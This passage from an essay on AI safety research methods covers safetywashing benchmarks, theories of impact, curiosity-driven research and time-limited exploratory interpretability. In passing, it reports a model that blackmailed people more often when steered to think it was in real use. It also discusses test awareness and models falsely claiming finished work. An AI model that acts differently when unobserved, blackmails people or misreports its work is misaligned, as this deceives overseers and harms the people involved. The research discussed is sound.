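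The team could make the pathway checkable by naming the committee it hopes to reach and the choice that committee faces, and by committing to report all ten results. It could also ask the members for their views before and after they read the memo, because a politician who quotes the memo in a speech may already have agreed with it.

### Measuring safety or measuring ability

Some evaluators want to improve measurement itself, so that later decisions rest on better tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives better measurement as one benefit of publishing results, since outsiders can then scrutinise the methods. The decision-makers here are other evaluators, who can act on a new benchmark only if it measures something they didn't already know.

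Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, and they tested this in *Safetywashing*. If they were right, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the title.

They first needed a single score for general ability. They took the results of a set of models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After putting the columns on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of benchmarks, *PC*₁, along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its row multiplied by those weights:

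Capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then compared it with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose you rank five models by ability, and a safety benchmark puts them in the same order except that the third and fourth change places. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, the correlation is:

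1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9, or 90%

A perfect match would give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings would give −100%. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
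| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

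For comparison, the ordinary ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general ability or with the computing power used in training.

WMDP correlates with capability as strongly as ETHICS does, but negatively, because more capable models know more that could help someone make a weapon. A company can't improve its WMDP score just by training a bigger model, so the benchmark is hard to misuse in this way.

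A release team that relied on TruthfulQA would mostly learn that its new model was more capable, which it already knew. That doesn't make the benchmark wrong, because if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users read fewer falsehoods. But researchers may not need to work on a problem that is going away by itself. Ren and colleagues would rather they studied problems that persist or get worse as models improve.

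A benchmark that correlates with ability across different models can also be useful for comparing methods on one model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, yet it can fairly compare two ways of adjusting the same model. But they don't trust researchers to use such benchmarks only in this way. One bias benchmark included a set of questions purely as a contrast to the real test, but Google DeepMind reported the results on those questions as a safety measure.

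For most areas, Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments that the work is essential for safety, then equally plausible arguments that it is just capabilities research or otherwise misguided. They found such arguments a poor guide to the correlations. This supports the worry that anyone can write a persuasive theory of impact for any project, but the evidence is limited because one member of the team wrote the arguments on both sides. A fairer test would have asked the researchers in each area to predict the correlations in advance.

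They also suggest why safetywashing happens. People may assume that anything by a well-known safety researcher is safety research, companies want good publicity, and applicants describe ordinary work as safety work to appeal to funders. The correlations can't show how often any of this happens, because a sincere researcher with a badly chosen benchmark would produce the same numbers.

The models were also small or old by today's standards, and correlations can change. Ren and colleagues say that some tests of resistance to misleading inputs may have measured something separate in earlier models but no longer do, so a benchmark's builders would have to keep checking whether theirs still does.

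### Built for a decision, or because it was feasible

Imagine two teams that test whether models lie. The first asks a company's release team what kind of lie would stop a launch. It learns that customers have complained about models claiming to have finished work they never did, so it writes 200 tasks that are tempting to fake. Before running the test, it agrees with the release team that the launch will be delayed if the model falsely claims to have finished more than 2% of the tasks. The second team already has 5,000 trivia questions with known answers, so it counts each wrong answer as a lie and calls the result an honesty benchmark. Both teams write at the start of their papers that the work will "inform release decisions".

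The second team may still have made something useful, and a company might adopt it later. A feasible benchmark can also serve a purpose that its scores don't show. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers study how people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a 77.7% correlation between GPQA scores and general ability. That is a good reason not to report a GPQA score as a measure of safety, but the questions could still work well in the experiments they were meant for.

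Dated records would help distinguish the two teams. The first could produce notes from its meeting with the release team and a threshold agreed before the results came in. The second could show that its work was meant to inform a decision if it had changed its questions after talking to someone who had to make one.

Replacing a test that has stopped working is also some evidence that someone needs its results. When OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on ExploitBench material, it built a replacement because it still needed to know what the model could do. A team that mainly wants a popular benchmark has less reason to do this, since a replacement makes old scores harder to compare and may attract fewer citations. But a slow replacement could have many other causes, such as a lack of money, so this is weaker evidence than a threshold agreed in advance.

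The best evidence would be a public log in which evaluators recorded, for each model they tested, what result would have led them to advise against release, what they advised and what the company then did, with sensitive details removed. If companies had released forty models and delayed three of them on the evaluators' advice, readers would know that evaluations sometimes affect release decisions. If the evaluators had never advised a delay, readers would need to find out whether all forty models were safe or whether no result would have led the evaluators to advise one.

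## Is it a mistake to choose research first and find its use later?

The team that turned 5,000 trivia questions into an honesty benchmark chose the project because it already had the questions. That may still have been a reasonable way to choose. People have made important discoveries without being able to name a use for them, and some researchers argue that requiring one in advance would have prevented those discoveries.

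### The case for following curiosity

Ngo made this argument in a 2023 reply to Segerie's critique of interpretability. He thought it was wrong to judge new science by listing its uses and finding them weak, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He asked readers to picture someone describing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was. In his view, alignment researchers spend too much effort working backwards from the outcomes they want, and too little working forwards towards research that gives them useful feedback. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault.

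Ngo went further in 2025, in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote of the most important breakthroughs that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance". Newton and Darwin would have struggled to predict how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo called this a provocative version of his claim. If it is right, requiring even an honest theory of impact can do harm, because researchers will drop questions for which they can't give one.

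David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered the DeepMind essay at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were selling in 1600. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own with Murano glass and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. Venice's senators doubled his salary because the instrument showed them ships hours before they could see them by eye. Galileo then pointed it at the sky and found moons around Jupiter.

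One reader objected that Galileo had worked for years on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun compelling. So Galileo had no practical use in mind, but he had a question and an instrument that might help answer it. Practical work also deserves some of the credit, because he owed the instrument to people trying to sell spectacles.

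Ngo and Bau defend slightly different views. Ngo expects science to be useful in ways nobody can foresee, while Bau thinks people should ask what thinking and belief are even if they have no practical reason to. Someone who accepts Bau's view doesn't need a theory of impact. A funder that exists to prevent catastrophes needs Ngo's view, since it has to believe that research driven by curiosity will eventually help.

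### How often research finds a use

Data on medical research give a better idea of how often curiosity leads to something useful than stories about Galileo and Newton can. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, traced 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), almost all those it funded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that private-sector patents later cited. Most of the commercial use they could detect therefore came through people other than the grant holders.

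They also compared grants by how applied the research looked. Software checked whether each grant's abstract mentioned a disease. Private patents cited research from 35% of the grants that mentioned one and 30% of the grants that didn't. Research focused on patients did no better than other research, and projects the NIH had asked for did about as well as projects scientists had proposed themselves.

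Naming a disease in a grant abstract is a little like naming a decision-maker in a theory of impact, and it was a poor predictor of whether anyone would use the work. If a funder had rejected every grant whose abstract didn't name a disease, it would have rejected nearly half of the grants that companies later cited. This is good evidence for Ngo's claim that use is hard to foresee.

The study by Li and colleagues is weaker evidence for choosing research out of curiosity, since it found little sign that basic research had substantially more impact than applied research. NIH reviewers had approved every grant, so the figures don't cover projects chosen on a whim. Patent citations are also an imperfect measure, because applicants make them to satisfy legal rules, and the count leaves out influence that passed through training or other articles. A patent shows that someone thought a result was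 useful, but it doesn't show that the result made anyone safer.

### Objections to the defence

Segerie replied that Ngo's argument "proves too much". If the uses of research can't be foreseen, the argument supports projects that will never help as much as projects that will. Its examples also come from successes, since people don't tell stories about astronomers who looked at the sky and found nothing.

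Suppose 10 projects out of 1,000 become great discoveries, and nobody could have foreseen a use for any of those 10 or for 900 of the other 990. A project with no foreseeable use then has a 1.1% chance (10 in 910) of becoming a great discovery, compared with 1% for projects in general. Newton's inability to write a theory of impact is therefore almost no reason to fund someone else who can't write one. But a funder that required a theory of impact would have rejected all 10 great discoveries.

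So Ngo's argument counts against making theories of impact compulsory, but anyone who uses it to defend a particular project needs a further reason. Ngo's reason for recommending interpretability was that he considered it the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and he thought this was enough. Another commenter thought that people who wanted such an understanding should develop mathematical theories of deep learning directly, and use interpretability to find out where those theories fail. Evidence could help settle this disagreement.

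In the 2025 discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai agreed that curiosity drives important discoveries, but asked whether it had also been the main driver of AI progress until the last few years, and so had created the danger that safety researchers now worry about. Dai suspected that some personal interests, including an early one in cryptocurrency, might also have done more harm than good.

Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aim aside when it began scaling up deep learning to get better scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact. He suggested checking whether researchers had held back from deep learning because critics said it explained nothing about the mind, but hadn't done so. Dai's point limits the defence of choosing research first, whoever is right about the history, because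 a researcher who can't foresee how a discovery will help also can't foresee how it will do harm.

Unforeseen uses may also come too late. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. In December 2025 it thought very capable AI might arrive in two to five years, and it particularly valued work that would help by then. In the patent study, private patents had generally cited a larger share of older grants, so a funder with a five-year horizon would have missed some of the benefit. Delay matters much less to someone who expects AI to develop slowly, though the team thinks regular feedback speeds up research in any case.

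The team also thinks the field already has too much curiosity-driven science, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. It accepts that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and says that some of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. They also find it hard to tell whether too many people are working on ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Ngo partly agreed with the team in 2023, when he wrote that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

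Moving everyone towards practical tests also has a drawback. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability projects do the extra work of understanding a model and then compete with simple methods that don't. Projects survive if they beat the simple methods, whether or not they explained anything. This resembles Wentworth's model of a field that fills up with whatever produces quick results, except that here the quick results come from practical tasks.

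### Can a rationalization be useful?

Ngo and Bau defend researchers who admit that they have no use in mind. Researchers who think of a use afterwards and come to believe in it are harder to defend, but some psychologists and philosophers think people can benefit from doing this.

People normally work out what to do from their beliefs and desires. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes rationalization as the reverse, in which people act first, then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopt them. Cushman gives the example of an infant who backs away from a ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it is right about heights, because natural selection shaped the instinct, even though it is wrong about why it moved. Cushman calls this kind of rationalization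 a useful fiction, because it turns information stored in instincts, habits and social norms into beliefs that a person can reason with.

A researcher's hunch might contain information in the same way. Someone who has watched experiments succeed and fail for ten years may be drawn to a good project without knowing why, and might discover the reason, or a better one, by trying to justify the choice. Cushman counts this as rationalization even if the new belief later guides what the person does. A theory of impact that began as a fiction could therefore later pass the counterfactual test.

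This works only if the original impulse was a good one. Cushman accepts that rationalizing would be counterproductive if people acted only from sound reasoning or error. Suppose you want a cookie, know that the cookies are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room by mistake. Deciding that the cookies must be in the living room makes things worse. How much a researcher should trust a hunch depends largely on the experience behind it. Someone who has spent ten years seeing which papers get accepted will mostly have learned to predict acceptance. Hardly anyone in AI safety has had repeated feedback on which projects prevent catastrophes, so instincts about impact deserve less trust than instincts about whether an experiment will work.

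Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, finds two benefits in sincere rationalization. It puts people under pressure to be consistent, which helps them work out which reasons are good to act on. It also leads them to make meaningful patterns out of options that were merely permissible. Suppose the builders of the deception detector chose it because the software was convenient, but told everyone they wanted to help the release team. When the release team asks for fewer false alarms, the builders have to help or admit they didn't mean it. And if the detector and another project were equally good to begin with, the story about helping release teams could lead the builders to choose later projects that build on the detector.

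A theory of impact written after the research was chosen brings both benefits only if someone holds the researcher to it. A reason given once on a grant form and never mentioned again puts little pressure on anyone to be consistent.

In *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations*, Tierney and Uhlmann reply that Cushman's main claims are open questions that need data. They first doubt that rationalization is so common, because in studies that follow people over time, attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. If the same holds for researchers, most of them choose projects for reasons they already have, and critics who see rationalization everywhere overestimate it.

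Tierney and Uhlmann accept that a made-up reason can influence later decisions. In one experiment, the race of the victims in a moral dilemma affected whether participants favoured weighing consequences or following fixed rules. The participants then applied the same principle to a second dilemma, in which the victims were of a different race. This supports Cushman's claim that rationalizations carry over to later decisions, but applying the same principle again doesn't seem to have improved anyone's reasoning. They also cite a study of hiring in which people who rationalized their decisions discriminated more by gender but thought themselves more objective.

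A late theory of impact could have the same effect. Suppose the detector loses to a baseline, and its builders decide that being readable matters more than catching lies. If they believe this, they may apply it to their next project and turn down a more accurate method, feeling that they are following a principle. The hiring study found only a correlation between rationalizing and discriminating, so it can't show that rationalizing made anyone's decisions worse. But it is a reason for researchers not to treat their confidence in a late theory as evidence for it.

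### Predicting a result and fitting a theory to it

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about whether a theory gains more support from predicting new results than from fitting known ones. Mendeleev predicted chemical elements that nobody had found, whereas Planck worked out his law of radiation to fit existing measurements, which philosophers call accommodation. Many people trust prediction more because anyone can fit a story to results they already know.

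Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, uses a mathematical model to work out when fitting a theory afterwards is better. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gives each idea a true quality *μ*. Researchers see only a measured quality, which includes an error *ε*:

measured quality = *μ* + *ε*

Suppose a theory allows 100 ideas whose true qualities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement errors have the same average and spread. If a researcher commits to an idea before seeing any data, the choice is no better than random, so its true and measured quality both average 0. If the researcher instead measures all 100 and picks the one that scores highest, its measured quality will average about 3.5 and its true quality about 1.8. The estimate is much too high, but the idea is still much better than a random pick.

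The answer can change when some theories are better than others. Making theorists predict first exposes the bad theories, a benefit Chen calls Darwinian Learning. Letting them see the data first improves their ideas, which he calls Statistical Learning. Theorizing afterwards finds better ideas only if Statistical Learning is larger than Darwinian Learning. For example, suppose that predicting first raises the share of good theories among published ones from 40% to 70%, and that ideas from good theories are 2 points better than ideas from bad ones. Darwinian Learning is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, so looking first is better only if seeing the data improves ideas by more than 0.6 points.

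In Chen's most extreme simulation, good theories rule out the worst 98% of ideas in advance and bad theories rule out none. Theorizing afterwards then lowers the quality of published ideas by 30% compared with theorizing first. The two approaches do equally well when good theories rule out the worst 75%, and theorizing afterwards does better when good and bad theories differ less than that. It also does better with large datasets. Chen concludes that theorizing afterwards is usually best in economics, where he considers the theories mature and the datasets huge.

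This doesn't justify writing the theory of impact last in AI safety research, because the comparison fails in several ways. Chen's researchers have a measurement of the thing they care about. The detector's builders have measured how well it catches lies, but not whether it changes a release decision, so their data can improve their theory of deception without improving their theory of impact. They would learn more about impact by talking to the release team.

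Chen also assumes that new data will eventually test each theory, and that each theory rules something out. He says economic theories that can't be tested this way "might as well be fairy tales". But funders rarely check impact statements later, and a promise to "advance understanding" rules out almost nothing. AI safety is also a young field, and its theories of impact probably vary a great deal in quality. In Chen's model, predicting first is better when quality varies this much.

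The comparison works better when someone goes on to test the late theory. For example, the builders might notice that their detector catches a particular kind of lie, decide that this would help the release team, and then try the detector on a new model. They would then have chosen their theory after one set of results and tested it on another.

### Exploring for a fixed time

DeepMind's guidance for exploratory projects is close to this. It tells researchers to start in a setting that is likely to matter for several reasons, such as real examples of models behaving deceptively, and to set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks. Until then, researchers can follow their curiosity, but they should check every few days whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a proxy task that their insight helps with, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. They can choose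 the task to fit what they found. If they can't find one, they should either stop or extend the project once, with another time limit.

In one of the team's examples, students compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. They noticed that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. Given the word "Wait", the ordinary model could continue fairly well by itself. The students guessed that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

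The students chose this task after they had the idea, but the experiment could still have failed, so it counts as a prediction even though nobody planned it at the start. The time limit is also a stop condition, which a researcher can set without knowing how the work will be useful.

The guidance limits how long researchers explore but not how many tasks they try at the end, so a worthless insight can seem useful by chance. If such an insight has a 5% chance of seeming to help with any one task, a researcher who tries 20 independent tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one where it seems to help. They could guard against this by reporting all 20 results and repeating the successful test on another model.

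Two weeks may also seem much too short for the kind of science Ngo has in mind. The team describes the limit as a time to decide deliberately whether to continue, and says that slower kinds of research need longer. Someone can also spend years on one hard problem by trying a new approach every two weeks, though this works better when there are many possible approaches than when a single idea takes a year to develop.

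Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked more loosely, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would take an interesting question or a strange behaviour and try things until it understood what was happening. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful along the way, and was wary of focusing on them too much. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening the pattern could make a model harder to jailbreak. They might never have found the pattern if they had begun by looking for a task.

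Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which revealed misbehaviour that the usual tests had missed, started in a similar way. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Yet the DeepMind essay also uses the suppression of test awareness as its worked example of a focused project, which starts with a theory of change and derives a task from it. The essay includes both descriptions, but a reader who saw only the worked example would probably assume that the research had begun with the theory.

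The DeepMind team gives two reasons why Lindsey's group could safely work without strict limits. The group was among the first to study the insides of new models, where almost any investigation might turn up something interesting, and its members had very good judgement about what to pursue. The team doubts that either reason applies to many of its readers. Researchers who want the same freedom will be tempted to think their judgement is good enough, but their record is better evidence of that than their own opinion.

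### Calling exploration by its name

Suppose a researcher wants to know how language models keep track of dates, mainly because it is puzzling. Here are two invented ways to describe the project:

> Deceptive models may need to know the date to recognise when they are being tested. This project will help companies detect deception before release by explaining how models represent dates.

> We do not know how models keep track of dates, and the existing explanations conflict. We have no safety application in mind. We will explore for four weeks, then look for a task where our findings help. If we do not find one by the end of week six, we will stop and publish what we tried.

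The work might be identical under either description, and the connection between dates and deception might be real. But the researcher has borrowed the first description's pathway from other people's work on deception, and would continue the project even if that pathway failed. A funder that accepts the first description will think it has paid for progress on deception, and may turn down a researcher who would have asked a release team what it needed. Reviewers will also judge the project by the wrong standard, and may reject a good puzzle because its link to deception is weak.

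The second description lets a funder decide how much exploration to pay for and compare the project with other exploratory work. It gives reviewers something to check in week six. It also leaves the researcher free to find a use later without pretending to have had one from the start. Ngo's and Bau's arguments support projects like this one, but not the first description, because a researcher who believes that nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery has no grounds for promising one.

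Researchers who admit that they chose their work before finding a use for it may lose funding if a funder expects a pathway to impact from the start. Some funders, such as ARM Fund, are flexible about this, but others are stricter. Funders could make it easier to be candid by setting aside part of their budget for exploration and asking those applicants for a question, a time limit and a record of earlier work instead of a pathway.
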